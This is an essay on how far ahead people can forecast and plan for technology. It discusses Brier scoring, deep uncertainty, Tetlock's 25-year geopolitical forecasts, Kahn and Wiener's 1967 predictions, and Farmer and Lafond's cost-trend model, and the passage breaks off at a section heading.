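# How far ahead people can plan for technology, and for the consequences of AI

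## What it means to plan far ahead for a technology

Planning far ahead for a technology means deciding what to do today about something whose main effects are years or decades away. Governments do this when they lay out a railway, and firms do it when they invest in a plant that has to earn money for thirty years. They know little about what the world will be like when the results arrive. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same difficulty because researchers can measure what AI systems do from month to month, but the effects on work or government may take far longer to appear.

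Most institutions look only a fairly short way ahead. According to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study, economists model fiscal policy a few quarters ahead, and business planners call anything beyond one year strategic. Defence analysts rarely look past ten years and almost never past fifteen, and official energy forecasts seldom extend beyond twenty. Lempert and colleagues accept that elections and quarterly reports account for some of this. But they put more weight on the difficulty of analysing the long run credibly, even for people who care about it, and on a long record of failed forecasts that has persuaded many that there is no point in trying. That conclusion is too quick because it treats planning as the same thing as forecasting.

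### Forecasts and plans

A plan is a choice about what to do now, given what may happen, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. Businesses often confuse both with a goal, which is what someone would like to happen, according to *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online textbook from OTexts. A carmaker that mistakes its sales target for a forecast may well build a factory it doesn't need.

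A plan can be good even when the forecast is poor, as with earthquakes. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and it does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. It counts a statement as a prediction only if it gives the date and time, the place and the magnitude. Its scientists can calculate the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area within a certain number of years. According to the American Geosciences Institute's *Can earthquakes be predicted?*, the agency therefore puts its effort into safer structures instead of short-term prediction. A stronger building saves lives whenever the earthquake comes. The policy still depends on a forecast, since nobody would pay for such buildings where earthquakes never happen, but that forecast is much less specific than a date, and seismologists can supply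 it.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) gives the more everyday example of a driver who keeps an umbrella in the car boot in case of rain. The umbrella is cheap and does no harm on a dry day, so the driver can ignore the weather forecast. The quality of the forecast matters more for the many decisions about technology that are expensive and can do harm if the future turns out differently.

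Lempert and colleagues describe two very long plans that worked. At the start of the Cold War, the United States and its allies set out to contain Soviet expansion until the Soviet system failed from its own contradictions, which it did about forty years later. In the late 1860s, US policymakers offered entrepreneurs large sums to build railways across North America, and those railways later supported a continent-wide industrial economy. The architects of containment believed the Soviet system would fail, but they did not need to know when. Their successors could continue the policy each year without knowing whether the collapse would come in 1960 or 1990. Lempert and colleagues also credit luck, and they note that the policy brought the world closer to nuclear war than anyone could wish. Because these two successes were picked in hindsight, they show that such plans sometimes work but not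 how often.

### Four things to foresee

Someone who had asked about the future of the car in its early years could have meant any of four things:

- What will it be able to do? Could a motor vehicle carry a family a hundred miles over ordinary roads without breaking down?
- When? In what year would it do so at a price that an ordinary wage could cover?
- How widely will people use it? What share of households would own a car, given the state of the roads, the cost of fuel and the competition from trams?
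- What will its use change? Where would people live and shop once most of them could drive, how many would die in collisions, and what would the exhaust do to city air?

A good engineer who understood engines could have made a fair attempt at the first question. The last question depended on where millions of families would choose to live and what town councils would let developers build. A forecaster could have been right about the machine, the date and the number of owners without ever thinking of the out-of-town shopping centre.

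Real forecasts often fail to separate these questions. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Wide access could mean thousands, millions or billions of people. Because what became the internet grew steadily, the forecast came true in different decades depending on which of these the reader picks. The forecasters predicted both a capability and its wide use, but didn't specify how many people would use it.

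Another forecast on his list, from 1977, was that the average car in the United States would get 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Anyone can check this forecast, but it isn't purely about engineering, because a national average depends on which cars people buy as well as on how efficient engines are.

The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France is an expensive example of a technology that worked but was used less than planners expected. Trains have run through it since 1994. Marchau and colleagues recount that most of the studies made beforehand badly overestimated the number of passengers because they left out low-cost airlines and changes in ferry prices. Twenty years after the opening, traffic was still below what the planners had expected. Better knowledge of tunnelling would not have prevented the mistake, which was about how travellers and rival firms would behave.

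### How to tell whether a forecast is any good

The forecast horizon, written h, is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. The 1977 fuel forecast for the year 2000 has h = 23 years. Muehlhauser counts a forecast as long-range when h is ten years or more. This cutoff is convenient but not agreed upon, as the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* points out.

Many forecasts are probabilities, which a single outcome can hardly refute. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecaster may have been wrong or just unlucky. Many forecasts are needed to tell error from bad luck. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, those given a 60% chance about 60% of the time, and so on.

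The usual way to put a number on accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not, which is 81 times higher. Exaggerating confidence also worsens the average score. Someone who correctly believes an event has a 70% chance will average 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.25 by saying 90%.

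Averaged over many questions, the arithmetic gives these results for four imaginary forecasters:

| Stated probability | How often the events happen | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |

The overconfident forecaster in the second row does worse than someone who answers 50% to everything. The forecaster in the third row is perfectly calibrated but may know nothing. Muehlhauser makes the same point with a fair coin. Anyone can be perfectly calibrated by giving heads a 50% chance, but they deserve no credit for it.

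That is why a score means little without a baseline, a simple rule that the forecaster has to beat. The rule might be "nothing changes", or "the trend of the last ten years continues", or a random pick among the possible answers. Suppose the forecaster in the last row is estimating the chance of a coup in each of a hundred countries, and that coups have always happened in about a tenth of them over such a period. Anyone with a list of past coups could say 10% every time and also score 0.09. Statisticians often express the comparison as

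skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

which is zero for the coup forecaster. For a forecaster who scores 0.09 where the baseline scores 0.25, it is 0.64. The same 0.09 can be impressive or worthless, then, depending on how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser found that old long-range forecasts seldom allow this comparison, and that most of them carry no probabilities in the first place.

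### Forecasts kept "for planning purposes"

Kenneth Arrow, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, saw a baseline test firsthand as a US Army weather officer during the Second World War. The Army commissioned him in September 1943 and posted him to a weather research facility in Asheville, North Carolina, according to a history by Till Düppe and Roy Weintraub excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Kenneth Arrow, weather officer* (2018). *Prediction*, by the economists Millner and Heyen (2018), quotes his account of what happened to the long-range forecasts.

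Some of Arrow's colleagues forecast the weather for the following month. The statisticians among the officers checked these forecasts against the actual weather and found that they "differed in no way from chance". The forecasters accepted the finding and asked to stop. Arrow recalled the reply as saying that the Commanding General was "well aware that the forecasts are no good" but "needs them for planning purposes".

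A month is much shorter than the horizons that matter for most technologies. Astronomers could predict an eclipse centuries ahead, while the weather officers could not forecast thirty days ahead, so how well anyone can forecast depends at least as much on the subject as on the length of h.

The general's position is not quite as foolish as it sounds. A staff that has to order fuel and clothing for next month must assume something about the weather, and it helps if every office assumes the same thing. But the average weather for that month in past years would have served the purpose just as well, and nobody would have mistaken it for knowledge. A worthless forecast does its damage when someone believes it and leaves the spare fuel behind. (Arrow published the story in 1991, more than four decades after the event, and gave the wording of the reply as approximate, so it is better evidence of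 an attitude than of a particular order.)

At Asheville, Arrow himself wrote a memorandum on how aircraft could use high-altitude winds to save fuel on North Atlantic crossings. The military did not act on it, but after the war the method became standard practice on those routes. Conversable Economist's *weather economics and ken arrow* (2014) quotes an interview from half a century later, in which he said he had learned from meteorology that being a science "was no guarantee of exactness".

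### Deep uncertainty

Despite their failures, the weather officers had past records that gave them the odds of rain in a given month, and everyone agreed on what counted as bad flying weather. People who plan for a new technology often have neither advantage. Lempert and colleagues call this deep uncertainty, which they define as a situation where people do not know, or cannot agree on, which model connects causes to effects, what probabilities to put into it, or how good or bad the possible outcomes would be. They took the word "deep" from a 2001 presentation by Arrow about the situation climate policymakers face.

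With cars, for example, planners may disagree about whether a new road will relieve traffic or attract more of it, which is a dispute about the model. They may accept the same model but have no basis for assigning odds to the price of fuel in thirty years. Or they may agree on all of that and still disagree about whether the spread of suburbs is a gain in living space or a loss of countryside, which no amount of data on engines or traffic would settle.

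In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Marchau and colleagues turn this distinction into a scale. Choosing a queue at the supermarket is low on the scale, since a shopper can put rough odds on which line will move. A driver who carries an umbrella is higher up, because he can't put odds on the weather but can list the possible futures, wet or dry. Uncertainty becomes deep when there are very many plausible futures, or when nobody can list them.

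People can also be deeply uncertain without noticing. In October 2008, Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, told Congress that he had found "a flaw in the model" he used to understand how the world works. For forty years he had thought the model worked exceptionally well, but he had learned little from its good record about when it would fail.

People disagree about whether to state probabilities at all in such cases. On climate change, Marchau and colleagues report, many researchers argue that future emissions are too uncertain for anyone to give reliable probabilities for the climate that will follow. Others reply that if experts don't give numbers, non-experts will supply worse ones. The reply is reasonable, because a council that decides against a higher sea wall is in effect betting that floods will stay low, whatever it says about probabilities. But this does not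 make the experts' numbers reliable. A sensible council would ask for them and then check how badly its plan would do if they were wrong.

Brier scores are of limited use here. They require questions that people can state precisely and eventually settle, and they don't apply to disagreements about values. A forecaster might score very well on what a technology will do by a given year and still leave most of a government's questions about it unanswered.

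How far ahead people can see is a separate question from how far ahead they need to see. The answer to the first differs for what a technology can do, when it will do it, how many people will use it and what will change as a result. It can be checked against the record, at least where somebody has kept the forecasts and compared them with a baseline. The answer to the second depends on the decision. Someone who can change course every year needs less foresight than someone building something that is hard to alter. In a model by Millner and Heyen, short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones for this reason. When planners need to see further than they can, they must find better forecasts or choose plans that depend less on forecasts.

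## How well people have forecast ten and twenty-five years out

Muehlhauser tried to find out how well people forecast over decades by collecting old predictions and counting how many came true. He did this for a grant-making foundation that relies on long-range forecasts, but he learned little, partly because of vague wording and missing probabilities. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. For example, a 1967 forecast put the number of people in the United States aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The two sources for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

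The forecasters also had little reason to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies, or with their funders, ever went back to check the results. Forecasters rarely answered the same questions as each other, so there was usually no way to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

A fair test needs precise questions, stated probabilities and a researcher who is still interested 25 years later. One study comes close.

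### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of forecasts from specialists in world politics, most of them about the next few years. He also asked a small number of people to look 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the long-range forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

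Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if at least one verifiable test explosion backed it up. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

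The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly. Nobody can predict who will be US president in 25 years, so questions like that would only have confirmed that forecasting is hard. They also left out countries such as Iceland, which anyone could have predicted would not become a nuclear power. Over 25 years, the event asked about happened in 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

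Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because they had worked or published on it. Nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. The rest were highly educated generalists.

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline assigns every country the same probability, equal to how often the event turned out to happen. It is demanding because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known those frequencies.

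| Subject and horizon | How often it happened | Baseline | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three horizons, the experts did better than the non-experts on the nuclear questions, averaging 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). On the border questions they did slightly worse, at 0.097 against 0.092, but that gap is small enough to be chance.

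Error grew with the horizon on both subjects, and it grew 2.5 times as fast on borders. Some growth is unavoidable, because more happens in 25 years than in five and rare events are easier to score well on. The baseline's error, which measures this unavoidable growth, rose by 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on both subjects. On borders the forecasters' error rose by about 0.09, so their knowledge of particular countries did not slow the decline in accuracy. The nuclear experts' error rose by only 0.03.

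The skill formula gives the same picture. At 25 years the nuclear experts had removed about half of the baseline's error and the non-experts about a fifth. The border forecasters had removed about a third of it at 5 and 10 years but only about a tenth at 25. (These figures come from rounded scores, so they are rough.)

A forecaster may also rank countries well by risk but get the probabilities wrong. Tetlock and colleagues measured ranking separately in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), their reply to three commentaries on the study. They calculated the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. As the forecast horizon lengthened from 5 to 25 years, the nuclear experts' score fell from 0.98 to 0.97 and the non-experts' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the score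 fell from 0.86 to 0.75, which is still well above guessing.

### Why expertise helped with weapons and not with borders

The nuclear experts gave Pakistan, North Korea and India average chances of 71% to 75% of declaring themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, while the non-experts gave them little more than 50%. The experts gave lower chances than the non-experts to most of the countries that never did so, such as Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%). Their main mistake was Iran, which they put at 52% and the non-experts put at 46%.

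One forecaster said in 1997 that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that powerful forces held most of them back. The forecaster thought the exceptions were India and Pakistan, which were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and North Korea, which was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that most of the experts, but few outsiders, reasoned this way.

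Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, argues that nuclear weapons are so technical that a well-informed newspaper reader may miss important points and think a bomb is easier to build than it is. Border disputes require less technical knowledge, so the reader is at less of a disadvantage. In another commentary, the political scientist Daniel Treisman puts more weight on how regular the causes are. Tetlock and colleagues report his view that expertise helps most when a subject follows rules that are real but not obvious. Experts have no advantage if the rules are obvious, because everyone gets the answer right, or if there are no rules, because nobody does. A country needs certain materials and a strong motive to build a bomb, whereas borders move for reasons that vary between disputes.

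Both explanations came after the results, so they are hypotheses to test on other subjects. If Treisman is right, people planning for a technology should ask how regular its causes are before they ask how far ahead they are looking.

### How much the study can prove

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. The long-range questions were never a priority in the original project. The samples were small and the test of expertise was crude. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought a risk was 3% had to write either 0 or 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The researchers had also deliberately picked questions that gave forecasters a chance of doing well, and the period turned out to be fairly calm.

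The small number of events limits the evidence even more. The 12% for nuclear weapons comes from five events in 42 questions, and those five involve only three countries, because both groups answered questions about Pakistan and North Korea. The reply to the commentaries reports that a decision-maker who acted whenever an expert's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms in only 4% of the other cases. But only one such event, Pakistan's 1998 tests, fell within five years of the forecasts, and 11 experts had estimated its probability, so the 82% must mean that nine of them put it at 30% or higher.

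The nuclear experts were on the right side of 50% in 96% of their forecasts, but someone who answered "no" every time would have managed about 92%. The forecasts above 50% are more informative, because in these the forecaster predicted something unusual. The experts were wrong in 23% of them and the non-experts in 45%.

The scores also depend on which events happened to occur. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a bomb, the experts' lead grew slightly. A nuclear war would have hurt the experts' scores more. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of one within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. There was no war, so the experts scored better. If there had been one in that decade, the experts' average Brier score on the war questions would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. A good record over twenty-five years without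 a rare disaster is weak evidence of skill at forecasting one, and such disasters are often what planners most want to know about.

The researchers also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it to a century. By just after 50 years, the curve has border forecasters doing no better than someone who always answers 50%, while nuclear experts still do better after 100 years. The last 75 years of the curve are a guess based on scores at three horizons, and always answering 50% is easy to beat when events are rare.

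Even with these limits, the study shows that people can forecast some political outcomes 25 years ahead. It can't show how common such successes are, because its questions weren't a random sample of what a government might want to know.

### What the 2005 book did not show

The "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) mostly looked three to five years ahead, since only a few of the ten-year ones had come due. People often cite the book as proof that forecasting is futile beyond that range, but Tetlock and colleagues now state that it contained no data bearing directly on the question.

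Tetlock bears some responsibility for the misunderstanding. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes from *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, Tetlock said that the accuracy of his experts had "declined toward chance five years out". Their accuracy did decline, but only slightly. According to figures Muehlhauser took from the 2005 book, the experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points over one or two years and about 16 over the longer period. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to about 13%. Non-experts were slightly better calibrated over the longer period.

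These scores are poor at both horizons. The experts struggled to beat people from other fields and, on questions such as economic growth and changes of leader, simple extrapolation. The book is therefore better evidence that some subjects are hard to forecast at any distance than that accuracy drops sharply after five years.

The Good Judgment Project, a later forecasting tournament, supports the same point over shorter horizons. Most of its questions ran for one to six months. On the longer ones, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before the question closed. The project's best forecasters still did much better than chance a year ahead, and were about as accurate then as at four months. Most people could not forecast those questions a year ahead, but the nuclear experts could still tell the countries apart 25 years ahead.

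### How small risks add up

Long-range questions are often about whether something will happen before a given date. The answer depends on how a small yearly risk builds up over time, and people often misjudge the total risk even when they have the yearly risk right.

Suppose an event has a chance f of happening in any one year. The chance of escaping it that year is 1 − f. If each year is independent of the others, the chance of escaping it for n years in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance that it happens at least once is

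P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A 1% yearly risk becomes a 63.4% risk over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Instead of using this formula, people tend either to add the yearly risks together, which gives too high an answer, or to apply the yearly figure to the whole period, which gives an answer that is far too low.

| Period | Correct | Adding | Keeping the yearly figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | 10% | 1% |
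| 25 years | 22.2% | 25% | 1% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 100% | 1% |

Adding up a small yearly risk over a decade gives nearly the right total. It is more dangerous for a planner to treat the yearly risk as the risk for the whole period. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, and a buyer who remembers only the 1% may skip insurance.

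Tetlock and colleagues checked whether their forecasters followed the formula for compounding a constant risk. Under it, a person who gives an event a 20% chance over five years should give it 36% over ten (two periods of five years) and 67% over 25 (five periods). The forecasters' answers differed from the formula by 8 percentage points on average, and from the result of simply adding the five-year chances by 10. Most of those who started at 10% or more gave estimates for the longer periods that were too low, as if they had stayed too close to their first number. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula.

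Their forecasts of nuclear war show the difference. The table compares each group's average answers with the results of applying the formula to that group's ten-year figure.

| Chance of nuclear war within | Experts | Formula | Non-experts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

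Only the experts' estimates fit together well, yet the experts and non-experts almost agree about the century as a whole.

A forecaster whose answer is lower than the formula's isn't always making a mistake. The formula assumes that the yearly risk is known, but nobody knows the yearly risk of nuclear war. Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is 1%, which would give a 63% chance of war over a century. But the correct answer is about 43%, half of the 87% chance that a 2% yearly risk would give. Each year without a war is also a reason to think the risk was low all along. Averaging the answers of people who disagree about the risk also gives a lower result than the formula, which may explain some of the non-experts' apparent incoherence. The researchers consider that the risk might change over time, at least for borders, but doubt that this explains the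 low answers in their period.

### What two futurists expected by 2000

The best-known set of long-range technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn had been a nuclear strategist at RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. The book lists 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

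Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities independently grade each forecast on the list after the century ended (Muehlhauser 2017 describes the procedure). A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant one that might still happen, and a 5 meant one that left the expert wondering what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or better, the threshold for counting as accurate.

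The panel gave its best ratings to cheap, high-capacity communication, the spread of computers through business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the many uses of lasers. It gave its worst ratings to human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

Accuracy depended heavily on the field. Albright divided the list into nine fields, including health, defence, aerospace and materials. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing power was already rising and its cost falling in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had a trend to follow.

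Whether 45% is a good result depends on how confident they were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. This could mean they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to happen, or only that they thought most of them fairly likely. Muehlhauser leans towards the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they describe as even bets, "give or take a factor of five". That implies chances of between 17% and 83%, so anything on the main list should have been above 83%.

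Giving each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance would have produced an average Brier score of about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. The list was a useful guide to which fields were advancing, particularly computing, but a company that invested as if every item were nearly certain would have lost money on more than half of them.

Earlier forecasters did about as well. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise helped a little at best, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help. The predictions were significantly less accurate about the effects of technology than about the technical changes themselves.

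### How selection and grading change the score

A futurist's record can look good or bad depending on which forecasts a grader picks. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers were 80% accurate, but a critic could list many failures elsewhere, such as hibernation and atomic mining. Muehlhauser complains that in much of the debate about long-range forecasting, each side lists the examples that suit it. People also remember famous futurists for the predictions that came true. Poast offers John Maynard Keynes as perhaps the classic success, because he warned in 1919 that the Treaty of Versailles would lead to great dangers. Judging Keynes as a forecaster would require looking at his other predictions, and at those of everyone else who wrote about the treaty.

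Easy questions can also produce a flattering score. Suppose Tetlock and colleagues had asked about all of the world's 200 or so countries instead of 21 candidates, and the nuclear experts had given every extra country a probability of zero. The experts' average error at 25 years would have dropped from 0.05 to about 0.005, though they knew nothing more. The baseline's error would have dropped nearly as much, so comparing the two would have shown that the improvement came mostly from easier questions. Albright's panel had no such baseline. Nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so some of the hits may have been obvious at the time.

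A forecast's score also depends on how strictly it is graded. On Albright's scale, an innovation that arrived in 2005 would have been a failure, because it was predicted by 2000. A grader who cares about the direction of technology might count it as a success, but someone who had to decide in 1990 whether to build a factory for it would not. Albright's panellists differed widely on how many of the innovations had occurred. They disagreed most about vague items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which a generous grader would find hard to mark wrong.

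A careful scoring rule can still give odd results. Muehlhauser commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) to check at least 400 old forecasts, and the study treated each one as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985, but the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women would be in registered employment in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which is fairly close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

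Conditional forecasts are even harder to grade. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to a level of war and violence not seen since 1945. As Poast points out, Mearsheimer assumed in his first footnote that NATO would dissolve, but it expanded instead. Western and Central Europe stayed at peace with one another, and many people counted the prediction as a failure. Poast concludes that it was "actually quite accurate", which is too generous, because nobody knows what would have happened if NATO had dissolved.

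Conditional forecasts are often the most useful kind, so it would be a pity if grading problems put people off them. A minister who hears that Iran has a 30% chance of becoming a nuclear power next year can't do much with the number alone. Tetlock and colleagues accept Poast's point that it would help far more to know how the chance would change if the United States eased its sanctions or threatened an attack.

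## How far technological trends can be projected

Kahn and Wiener did best on computers, where they already had a trend to follow. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how far ahead a forecaster can rely on such trends. They collected the yearly costs of technologies ranging from transistors to milk. Using only data from before a chosen past date, they extended the recent trend by up to 20 years. Because they made every forecast with the same simple rule, they could measure how fast the errors grew as they forecast further ahead.

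### Extending a cost trend

The rule comes from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use the name for any technology whose cost falls by roughly the same percentage each year. Solar panels, excluding installation, became about 10% cheaper each year between 1980 and 2013.

A constant percentage fall becomes a straight line if the forecaster works with the logarithm of the cost, adjusted for inflation. Writing y for that logarithm, Farmer and Lafond assume that

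y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

where μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when the cost is falling. The shock is whatever else happened that year, such as a jump in the price of materials. Its typical size, the standard deviation, is K. Solar modules have a K of 0.15, so in an ordinary year their price ends up about 15% above or below where the trend would have put it. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

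In a random walk, shocks have lasting effects, so if a shortage pushes up the price of solar modules this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. A forecaster who instead draws a straight line through all the past prices expects the price to return to the line immediately. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

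The forecast takes today's cost and continues the average change of the last m years:

forecast of y = y(today) + h × average yearly change

If the shocks in different years are unrelated, the variance of the error (its average squared size) is about

K² × (h + h²/m)

The h inside the brackets comes from accumulating shocks. Each extra year adds another shock, so this part of the variance grows in proportion to the horizon, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend exactly.

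The h²/m term comes from misjudging the trend. A forecaster who thinks a cost is falling by 10% a year when the true rate is 8% will be slightly wrong next year, and the error grows every year after that. A longer record makes the misjudgment smaller. This term exceeds the variance from accumulated shocks once h is greater than m, meaning the forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back. That is a problem for trends in AI capability, many of which rest on only a few years of measurements.

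### Solar modules and memory chips

With 30 years of data on solar modules and a ten-year horizon, the bracket is 10 + 100/30 = 13.3. Multiplying by K² (0.0225) gives a variance of 0.30, or a standard deviation of 0.55. Since y is a logarithm, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.55, or about 1.7. If the model is right, the actual price will be within that factor of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. At a 20-year horizon, the factor is 2.4 with 30 years of data and would be 4.5 with only five.

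In Farmer and Lafond's test, the actual squared errors were about twice what the formula predicts, because the shocks in neighbouring years are related, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. The last column of the table applies their correction for this. They chose the strength of the correction to match the errors in the same test, so the good fit that followed is partly a result of that choice.

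| Technology and horizon | Expected fall in cost | Typical error, simple formula | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, 10 years | 2.7-fold | factor of 1.7 | factor of 2.1 |
| Solar modules, 20 years | 7.4-fold | factor of 2.4 | factor of 3.2 |
| Memory chips, 10 years | 90-fold | factor of 4 | factor of 6.4 |
| Memory chips, 20 years | 8,000-fold | factor of 9 | factor of 20 |

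Memory chips have a K of 0.38. Across the whole data set, as with memory chips, technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

The prices of technologies that improve quickly are therefore harder to predict, but the direction of change is not necessarily harder to predict. A computer maker looking 20 years ahead could easily be wrong about the price of memory by a factor of 20, but would still have good reason to expect it to be far cheaper than today.

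Under this model, confidence about the direction of costs grows with the horizon. The formula gives solar modules roughly a one in four chance of costing more next year than this year, since one bad shock can outweigh a year's progress. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at only about 5%. If the trend continues, 17 years of progress will probably outweigh the shocks.

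The price itself is much less certain. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the method's central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 in 2013 dollars. The range is $0.05 to $0.42 within one standard deviation and $0.02 to $1.18 within two. Almost any plausible 2030 price will fall inside the wider range, so that price alone will be little evidence of whether the method works.

A planner or investor may only need to know the odds that one technology will be cheaper than another, not the future price of either. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar modules that cost a third as much in 2013 and has no trend up or down. Solar would have an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years, in 2024. If the rival's cost stayed constant, solar would have a nearly 80% chance of being cheaper after 20 years.

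### How much evidence there is at twenty years

The test included 6,391 forecasts, but they are far from independent. Each forecast used only the previous six years of costs, so a single series could supply hundreds of overlapping forecasts, and long series supplied the most. The series for milk in the United States covers 79 years, while most of the others cover fewer than 25. Based on the lengths of the series, milk accounts for 1,270 of the forecasts, or about a fifth.

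The evidence is thinnest for 20-year forecasts, the longest horizon. Only nine of the technologies have records long enough to test them, and 54 of the resulting 121 forecasts are about milk. Farmer and Lafond checked whether the results depended on a few series by giving every technology equal weight and, separately, by removing half of them at random. Neither change made a real difference. These checks are reassuring about horizons of about ten years, but they can't make up for the shortage of long records.

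Progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted at longer horizons. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that, there was some evidence that the forecasts were biased towards optimism, though this evidence came from fewer technologies.

The way the sample was selected is a more serious limit. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record. These included crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. Dropping them makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but a planner in 1970 couldn't have known which technologies' costs would fall over the next thirty years.

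Expecting nuclear power to get cheaper would have been a costly mistake. It became commercial in the 1950s, at about the same time as solar cells found their first practical use, and many people would have expected the cost of both to fall. Instead, the cost of nuclear electricity rose two- or threefold. For several decades, experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Once costs were rising, mechanically extending the record would at least have predicted the direction correctly, but early on there was no record to extend.

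Long-running trends can also break. The cost of building coal plants in the United States fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. Some of the 53 technologies had such breaks, so the measured errors include their effects. The formula can therefore allow for an ordinary number of breaks, but it cannot predict when one will happen. A firm that depends on a single technology would still need to ask what could stop the trend, such as a shortage of a raw material or a new safety rule.

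### Does time or production bring costs down?

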